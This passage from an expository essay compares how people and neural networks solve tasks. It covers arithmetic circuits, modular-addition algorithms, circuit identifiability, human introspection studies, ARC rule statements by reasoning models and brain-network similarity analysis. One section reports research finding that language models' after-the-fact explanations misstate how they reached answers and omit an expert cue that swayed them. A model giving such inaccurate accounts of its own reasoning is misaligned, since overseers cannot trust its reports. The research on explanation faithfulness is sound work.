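These three accounts overlap. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 would respond to even numbers, and one that reads the circle with period 10 would respond to a last digit, so some of the heuristics may be computed from the helix. Anthropic's two paths also separate approximate size from last digit, as the long-period and short-period circles do. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several, and they found that the helix for the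 sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

None of the three accounts includes a carry, but the models in the first two studies had little opportunity to use one because they received each number as a single token. The digits were not laid out in columns for them, as they are for a schoolchild. Firestone warned about this kind of constraint. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, receive every digit as a separate token and must combine the digits. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one for each digit position. A fair test of whether networks carry would start with models that receive digits separately.

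### The clock and the pizza

Smaller networks allow a more exact comparison. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed point, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually arranged the numbers around circles, but used the circles in two different ways.

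In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and checks which answer lies at the resulting angle. In the pizza algorithm, it finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same total lie on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoints for a total of 10 lie on the line between 5 and 11. The lines for different totals divide the circle into slices, like a pizza, and the network determines which slice the midpoint falls in.

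For numbers *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on an ordinary clock face. The network chooses the answer with the highest score. The cosine that both formulas share is largest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It does not depend on *c*, so it leaves the order of the answers unchanged unless it is zero, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores. On a 12-hour clock, the right answer to four sums with a total of 10 gets these scores:

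| Sum | Difference | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 + 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 2 + 8 from 1 + 7, even though the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the algorithm is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite.

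Zhong and colleagues found the clock algorithm in an ordinary transformer and the pizza algorithm in one with fixed attention, which could not adjust how much information it took from each position. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two numbers, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and adjustable attention makes multiplication possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. A modest change in design can therefore lead to a different algorithm for the same task.

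The networks use several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When the team restricted the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for pairs whose numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the clock network reached 100%. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

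The contrast also appears in the complete networks. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.85 for the clock network but 0.17 for the pizza network, where the difference between the numbers accounted for most of the variation. An experimenter could detect this from the scores without looking inside either network, but could miss it by recording only whether the answers were right. Like response times in people, the scores carry information about the steps used to reach an answer.

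Some researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are fundamentally different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a pair of positions on two circles as a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Addition converts each point on the torus into a point on a single circle of answers. The paper hypothesises that both networks approximate this conversion and differ only in the intermediate steps. However, the conversion nearly restates the problem, so two networks could share it and still have different strategies.

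*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a more specific claim, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 is 10. The paper presents evidence that both networks do something roughly similar, with separate clusters of neurons each narrowing down the answer until only one remains. The two networks could share this general plan and still differ in how each cluster works, as their scores indicate. Whether they count as using the same strategy depends on how much detail the comparison includes, as it does when one of the two systems is a person.

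### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen standards leave only one candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether circuit explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check a very large number of candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations give this result. For instance, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

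The team first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits, which had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average. Even one unit can have two interpretations. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs might have a value of 0, 1 or 2. If any value above 0 counts as "on", the unit detects whether at least one input is 1, but if only 2 counts, it detects whether both are.

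They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might hold each one's variables. They tested each place by swapping activations, as in the carry example. Both algorithms passed perfectly, so a researcher who had thought of only one would have found excellent evidence for it. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

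Bigger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a researcher has few chances to find a swap that distinguishes two explanations. Sums of numbers up to 99 offer far more chances, so the problem could be less severe for addition in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they want anyone who thinks the results don't to show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

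An engineer can reasonably use any explanation that lets her predict or correct a model's errors, even if it is not the only one. This does not help someone who wants to know whether a network adds as people do, because two explanations that work equally well could lead to opposite answers. In these experiments, the suggested rule of choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in combining several kinds of evidence and in stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

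### Whether different circuits do the same job

The findings of two 2026 papers on this problem in language models seem to conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five models a copying task, in which a series of words appears, breaks off and starts again later, and the model must supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were. A standard search program produced 75 circuits, and those for common words looked quite different from those for rare words. In the largest model, even two searches with equally common words produced circuits that overlapped by only about 39%.

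The circuits still did much the same job. Connections that the program found for only one level of word frequency improved performance at the other levels 81–97% as much as at their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect a difference there. They concluded that the search program picks one of many equivalent circuits. In the largest model, however, circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones, while those found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones.

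*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings of the analysis while keeping the model and the task fixed. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of the 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than 4% of their connections. The most common result attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers.

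Mahale also measured the circuits' error consistency (kappa), which is how often two systems are right or wrong on the same cases, corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the search does not find interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

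Small circuits may explain some of the low kappa, but not all of it. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right only about half the time, so they may well fail on different sentences. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. Two large circuits could still share their main steps and fail on different sentences because each lacks different details. Mahale's study is also a preprint by a single author, on one model and one task.

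Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and tested whether circuits stayed accurate on other words, whereas Mahale varied the method and compared errors sentence by sentence. Both results can be correct, and both make it unsafe to assume that a discovered circuit is the only one for a task. If one study finds a circuit in the early layers and another finds one in the late layers, the model may not have two strategies.

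### Comparing a circuit with a person

To show that a network differs from people, a researcher only needs to show that no explanation that passes the tests uses the human method. She does not need to find the one true explanation of the network. For carrying, she would look throughout the network for anything that acts as a carry when swapped. The results of Méloux and colleagues complicate this search, because she may find a "carry" in a network that does not use one if she allows too many ways of interpreting the units, or miss a real carry stored in an unfamiliar form if she allows too few.

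A researcher comparing a network with people also needs to know which human method to use for the comparison. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics they found in language models with the column method that children learn, but an adult who adds 36 and 59 mentally may round, recall and estimate. The present evidence supports only the claim that these models do not appear to use the school method on short sums in which each number is a single token. It does not show that they add differently from people in general. Whether their methods are worse is a separate question about errors in reasoning, which this evidence does not settle.

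Researchers cannot swap activations in a person, so a direct comparison between people and models has to use predictions that apply to both. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, but a model with a slightly low estimate and the correct last digit would also get 85. The sum 34 + 55 would be more informative because it needs no carry. A person adding in columns should rarely answer 79 or 99, whereas a model that combines an estimate with a last digit could make either mistake if its estimate were far enough off.

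## What people and models say about how they solved a task

Experimenters can ask people and language models, but not animals, how they reached an answer. A person's description of her method may include steps that her answers and response times do not reveal, but it may also be wrong.

### When people misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

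In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. They may have been partly right, since some students named Tide without learning the related pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept that other causes could have mattered more than the ones they tested.

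Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons usually judge what would be a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than consult a memory of what happened in their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving people a job application in which five facts varied, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such facts would influence someone. The researchers calculated the actual influence by comparing ratings with and without each fact. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

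| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98), presumably because everyone knows which facts should affect a judgment of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The experiment is less decisive than these correlations suggest, because each correlation compares averages for only five facts. A later reanalysis also disputed the statistics and found evidence that the participants had some access to their reasons.

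### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. They can report it directly if they think aloud during the task, but if they are asked afterwards, they have to retrieve it and may have lost some of it. If asked about something they never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, they can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon can therefore accept many of Nisbett and Wilson's results without dismissing verbal reports altogether.

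The two sides disagree about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when he questioned them. He also gave some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

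Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the people who correctly reported the hint may have been guessing. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who did not report the hint described the solution as arriving in one step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned it. A thought that leads straight to an action may leave short-term memory before anyone can ask about it. This explains why people failed to report the useful hint better than it explains why people wrongly credited the useless one.

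Someone who agrees that she divided a problem into smaller goals may do so only because it sounds sensible. Her report is stronger evidence that she remembers the goals if she names them herself and they match her moves.

People can also apply a rule better than they can state it. In experiments where people learned to sort figures by a hidden rule, 20–25% of the descriptions from successful learners were defective, usually because they were too broad. In a later study, people wrote down their rules and sorted some figures, then sorted them again a week later from the written rules. Their second attempts agreed more closely with those of strangers using the same written rules than with their own first attempts. All the attempts were similar, but people had apparently known something the first time that they did not write down. A rule that someone writes just after solving a puzzle is therefore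 useful evidence, but it may be incomplete.

### An ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell of the answer must be correct. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

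People see the grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as text, with a number for each colour. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, all the successful AI approaches have depended on this text format. The numbers are supposed to be arbitrary labels, but they can matter, as the following made-up puzzle with one-row grids shows.

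| | Input | Input as numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | red, red, green, red, red | 2 2 3 2 2 | green (3) |
| Demonstration | blue, yellow, cyan | 1 4 8 | yellow (4) |
| Test | green, grey, brown | 3 5 9 | ? |

Most people would probably say that the output is the middle colour, so the answer is grey. A solver could also find the rarest numbers in the row and choose the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. In the row with four reds, green is the single rarest colour. In the other two rows every colour appears once, and the second smallest numbers are 4 and 5. This rule ignores position, but it fits both demonstrations and also gives grey. If the test row were grey, green, brown (5 3 9), the middle rule would give green and the number rule would still give grey.

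Claude Sonnet 4 stated the number rule for a real puzzle of this kind and got the right answer. OpenAI's o3 stated the middle rule.

### The rules behind right answers

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested both models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built by hand and described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks.

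Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Each model had to give the output grid and state its rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand, classing a rule as intended if it captured the puzzle designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. To check the sorting, four team members independently classified 192 rules. On average, two members agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.70.

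The human data came from the earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which 415 people solved the puzzles as pictures. They had three attempts at each task, but Beger and colleagues counted only the first, as they did for the models.

The table gives the results when the models could write and run Python programs. The last column includes tasks with wrong answers. Its figures for text are calculated from the published shares for right and wrong answers.

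| Solver and format | Right answers | Intended rule, among right answers | Intended rule, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
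| People, images | 73% | 91.1% of classifiable rules | not recorded |

With text input, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Some of these rules used the order of the colour numbers, and others replaced a concept with a feature that happened to correlate with it. In a puzzle about which of several overlapping shapes was at the bottom, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule worked for the demonstrations but would fail on a slightly different pile.

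Accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended concept, by 18 and 14 percentage points respectively. It did not overstate this for Claude, which stated the intended rule in 30% of the tasks it got wrong. Judged by the rules they stated, o3 and Claude found the intended concept equally often, although their accuracy differed by about 21 points.

When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. They often stated the rule correctly but drew the wrong grid, for example by misjudging its size or misplacing an object slightly. These perceptual errors appeared in 49% of o3's tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the image tasks right, probably because it could not use image-processing programs to read the grid. Firestone's advice to remove a constraint and repeat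 the test works well here, because supplying the grid as text removes the difficulty of seeing it.

The comparison with people is less certain because about 19% of the human rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. The human share of intended rules would be 93% if all of these were intended and 74%, about the same as o3's, if none were. The difference is clearer in the rules that the researchers classified as unintended, which made up 3% of the human rules for right answers and 21% of o3's.

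People also had no numbers standing for colours to exploit, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text. When o3 worked from images, 19% of its right answers still came with an unintended rule, so the text format may not be the main cause of its shortcuts. However, o3 could have used Python to turn the images into numbers.

### From a stated rule to a strategy

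These results show what the models stated, but a model could solve a puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid matched the one the stated rule would produce. It did in over 90% of cases in every condition they examined, and in 98% for o3 with text.

This agreement does not prove that the rule caused the output. The requested answer format put the rule before the grid, so the wording of the rule could have influenced the grid. But the models had already worked on the puzzle in their reasoning, and that reasoning could have produced both the rule and the grid. A model could also find the grid by some other method and then write a rule to fit it. In the made-up puzzle, the answer "grey" fits both rules, so it cannot show which one the solver used.

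Wrong answers are better evidence than right ones of whether a model used the rule it stated. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's stated rule was to remove the two smallest, using the colour numbers to break ties, and its grid was wrong. When the puzzles were given as text, 52% of o3's wrong answers came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, and 9% came with the intended rule. Since o3's grids nearly always matched its stated rules, most of the wrong grids in the first group must have been the ones the unintended rules would produce. That would be a strange coincidence if o3 had used the intended rule and made up the other one afterwards. A more direct test would be to replace the stated rule with a different one before the model writes the grid, and check whether the grid changes to match.

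Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using puzzles from the original ARC. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which should make no difference to a solver that treats the digits as labels. Accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The model clearly depended on the digits, but perhaps only because it had seen many ARC puzzles in that form during training, so the drop does not show that it used their numerical order.

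The models also did not have one fixed strategy for each puzzle. When the team gave them 48 of the tasks three times, the overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of cases. Siegler found that children also switch between methods when they add small numbers.

The human rules also have weaknesses. Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants to describe their rule only after they had solved the task. People who failed may have used odd rules that nobody recorded, or they may have understood the concept but made a mistake while colouring the grid. Those who succeeded knew their answer was right when they wrote their descriptions, whereas the models weren't told whether theirs was. The researchers also excluded 55 participants who gave empty or nonsensical explanations. This was a reasonable way to remove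 people who weren't trying, but it makes the remaining human descriptions look better.

Newer models have replaced all three that Beger and colleagues studied, and the team did not classify the rules of any of the replacements. The shares of intended rules therefore describe only those three models and are weak evidence of how current models solve the puzzles.

### Explanations given after the answer

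Asking a language model to explain an answer it has already given is more like asking shoppers why they chose a pair of stockings than having someone think aloud. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such explanations cannot reveal how the model produced the answer. The model generates an explanation by predicting more text, without a record of its weights or activations, so the result is text that resembles a justification. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description, because its circuit did not do so.

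The argument does not prove that accurate explanations are impossible. Some of what the model computed for its answer could still influence the explanation through the model's attention heads, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared models' explanations of their answers with a cause that the experimenter controlled. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64–68 percentage points in three small models, from about 22% without it. The models then completed a sentence explaining their choice. In three of the four models tested, the explanation attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and in the fourth it did so in 6.4%.

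These omissions are as striking as those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, but they come from explanations written after the answer. The results do not measure how often a reasoning model omits an influence from the steps it writes before answering. Ericsson and Simon's distinction suggests that this rate could be quite different.

An omission also has two possible causes, since the process that writes the explanation may not use the cue or may use it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to distinguish the two, and required any intervention meant to act through the cue to be compared with a similar one from which the cue's identity has been removed. Only the extra effect counts as evidence that the explanation draws on the cue. For example, a researcher might copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. If activations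 from a run with a different cue change the explanation just as much, the effect does not depend on what the cue was.

In the strongest case among the three main models, a pattern of activity predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and altering it clearly changed the explanation. The effect was larger than that of altering a random pattern with similar geometry, a control many researchers would have accepted as sufficient. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels of the cues and fitted another pattern in the same way. Altering this meaningless pattern produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of that effect did not depend on the cue's identity. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts.

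Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish a link between the cue and the explanations, since the models could have used the cue in some way the tests missed. The study is a preprint by a single author, and larger models may behave differently. Nisbett and Wilson's criterion offers a simpler test that also works on models whose weights are secret. A researcher could show a second model the question and the first model's answer, and ask it to explain the choice. If its guesses were as accurate as the first model's explanations, those explanations would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

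## Comparing the insides of brains and networks

Neuroscientists can record brain activity in a person or monkey looking at a picture, and researchers can give a network the same picture and record the activity of every unit. These measurements do not depend on anyone's ability to describe a method. They also capture the processing between the picture and the answer, where two equally accurate strategies should differ.

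However, the two sets of measurements cannot be matched item by item, because no neuron in a monkey is the counterpart of a particular unit in a network. A researcher can read all 4,096 units of a network layer exactly, while electrodes in a monkey's brain may sample only a few hundred places. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a common method in people, covers more of the brain, but it measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Neurons also respond slightly differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers therefore have to choose a description that fits both systems, and their choice affects how alike the systems look.

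### Prediction and similarity

In linear prediction, researchers try to work out each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. They use a weighted sum:

*ŷ* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Here *ŷ* is the predicted response to a picture and *a*ₖ is the activity of unit *k* for that picture. The researchers fit the constant *b* and the weights *w*ₖ separately for each neuron, using most of the pictures, and test the predictions on the rest. They also show each picture many times to estimate how much of the variation in the neuron's response depends on the picture and how much is noise. The score is the share of the picture-dependent variation that the network predicts.

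A more flexible formula could give higher scores, but they would be less informative about the network. Since a neuron's response depends on the pixels, a complicated enough formula could predict it from the pixels alone, but the formula would then be doing the visual processing that the network is supposed to explain. A weighted sum leaves most of that processing to the network.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no formula linking units to neurons, which *Representational geometry* (2013) presents as its main convenience. The researcher compares the brain's responses to every pair of pictures, does the same for the network, and checks whether the two systems respond similarly to the same pairs. She records the comparisons in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per picture. A common formula for its entries is:

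*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of activity values for picture *i*, and *r* is the correlation between two such lists. *D* is 0 if the two lists rise and fall together and 2 if they are exact opposites. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as capturing which distinctions between pictures a system emphasises. The RSA score is the correlation between the brain's matrix and the network's.

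### Four pictures and two systems

Suppose one system has three units that respond only to an object's shape, and another has three that respond only to its surface texture. The units respond to four pictures as follows.

| Picture | Shape system | Texture system |
|---|---|---|
| Furry cat | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Furry dog | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 5, 3 |
| Glazed mug | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Glazed teapot | 1, 0, 2 | 5, 1, 3 |

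To compare the cat and the dog in the shape system, we subtract the average, 1, from each value, which leaves 1, 0, −1 for the cat and 0, 1, −1 for the dog. Multiplying the matching values and adding the products gives 1. The squares of each list add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/2 and the dissimilarity is 0.5. The other pairs complete the matrix:

| | Cat | Dog | Mug | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
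| Cat | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mug | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Teapot | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The texture system gives exactly the same matrix, so the RSA score is 1, the highest possible, even though neither system has information about the feature the other uses. The score is high because the pictures with similar shapes also have similar textures. The two animals have similar shapes and fur, and the two pots have similar shapes and glaze.

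Now suppose we replace two of the pictures with a dog that has the mug's glaze and a mug covered in the dog's fur. The shape system's matrix stays the same. In the texture system, the cat is now close to the mug and far from the dog, and the RSA score falls to −0.93.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect and the change between picture sets a modulation effect. In their example, one system responds to how shiny an object is and the other to its overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both.

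### Results from the visual cortex

Much of this research concerns the ventral stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 1,960 pictures of 49 objects for a tenth of a second each, and the team averaged the responses over 47 showings. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared on random backgrounds that gave no clue to what they were.

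The team compared the recordings with three deep networks and three older models of vision. They took equal numbers of units and recording sites, added noise to the units to match the noise in the neurons, and trained simple classifiers on each to identify the kind of object. The older models did little better than chance. The best deep network did about as well as IT cortex.

This showed only that the network's units and the IT neurons carried equally useful information, so Cadieu and colleagues also applied both similarity measures. In linear prediction, the deep networks predicted IT responses about as well as the V4 recordings did, but no model accounted for all the picture-dependent variation. In RSA, the two best networks were more similar to IT than V4 was, but less similar than one half of the IT sites was to the other half. After the team fitted the networks' activity to the IT recordings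 with weighted sums, RSA showed that these two networks matched IT as well as the two halves matched each other. The size of the gap between the networks and IT therefore depended on the method of comparison.

V4 and the best network also predicted IT about equally well overall, but they did well at different sites. Across the sites, their scores correlated at only 0.48, compared with 0.96 for the two best networks, so V4 and the network may have accounted for different parts of IT's activity. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, give a similar warning about RSA. They describe a study in which people's behaviour and brain scans both correlated strongly with a network, even though the behaviour and the scans had strikingly different patterns of similarity.

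Later studies compared the order of processing in networks and brains. According to *STSBench* (2026), these studies show that a network's early layers predict activity in V1 and its later layers predict activity in V4 and IT. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) used RSA on 118 images to compare each network layer with both fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity each millisecond. MEG studies have found that early layers resemble brain activity soon after the picture appears, while deeper layers resemble later activity.

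A network can predict brain activity accurately without a hierarchy of stages, so accurate prediction is not enough to show that brains and networks analyse pictures through the same stages. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI recordings from human areas V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas together, while another had a separate branch for each area. The branches did not need to form a series of stages to predict the areas accurately.

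In Cadieu and colleagues' study, the networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted IT better. Later studies give less reason to think that engineers can produce better models of the brain simply by improving accuracy. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) compared nine networks with human fMRI. Quite different designs predicted IT well once the researchers had trained them on object recognition and reweighted their features to fit the brain data. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) reports that networks trained only to predict fMRI activity rival the best networks trained on visual tasks.

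Researchers track such scores on a public benchmark called Brain-Score. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) point out that Brain-Score's measures do not correlate highly with one another, so it is unclear which model is the most brain-like overall. They add that more accurate networks are not necessarily more like people, as Fel and colleagues also found with heat maps. A network's accuracy is therefore no longer a good reason to expect it to work like a brain.

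### High scores from a single patch

Dujmović and colleagues showed that a high RSA score can be misleading. They added a small patch to pictures that an earlier team had shown to macaques, in a position that depended on the kind of object. In one version, they put the patches in similar positions for kinds of object that produced similar activity in the monkeys' IT cortex. A network trained on these pictures relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy was near chance without it. Yet its RSA score with IT was as high as that of a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures.

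When the team placed the patches in positions unrelated to the IT activity, the network again learned to rely on them, but its RSA score was much lower. The score therefore depended on where the patches were, although both networks used the same kind of shortcut.

The team had used the monkeys' brain activity to place the patches, and ordinary photographs contain no such clue. To address this possible objection, they ran another experiment that compared networks with human fMRI. They placed a single telltale pixel according to the categories alone, so that the pixels for human faces and animal faces were close together and those for living and lifeless things were far apart. The network that relied on these pixels matched the human IT cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. When the pixels were in random places, the match was significantly worse.

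Ordinary photographs have a similar structure, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. A network that used any one of these features could have a similarity matrix like the brain's. Dujmović and colleagues accept that they have not shown this explains any published result, because nobody has identified the feature responsible.

The problem may also be smaller when two features are only partly correlated, rather than perfectly correlated as in my example. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks were trained on artificial pictures in which the correlation between shape and texture varied. The networks' RSA results depended mostly on the feature they were trained to classify, even when the other feature was fairly strongly correlated with it.

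RSA can also make similar systems look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that each learned to output two features, one of which could be harder than the other. Under RSA, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked more similar to a network that output only simple features than to each other. Simple features can account for most of the variation in a network's activity, so they can dominate the comparison even when researchers are interested in a harder computation.

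The best remedy is to choose pictures that separate the candidate features, like the glazed dog and the furry mug. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (2024) recommends this. Wardle and Baker describe a study whose pictures separated being alive from looking alive. The networks grouped the objects mainly by whether they were animate, while the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the human counterpart of IT, grouped them mainly by appearance, a difference that an ordinary set of photographs could have hidden.

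### Model metamers

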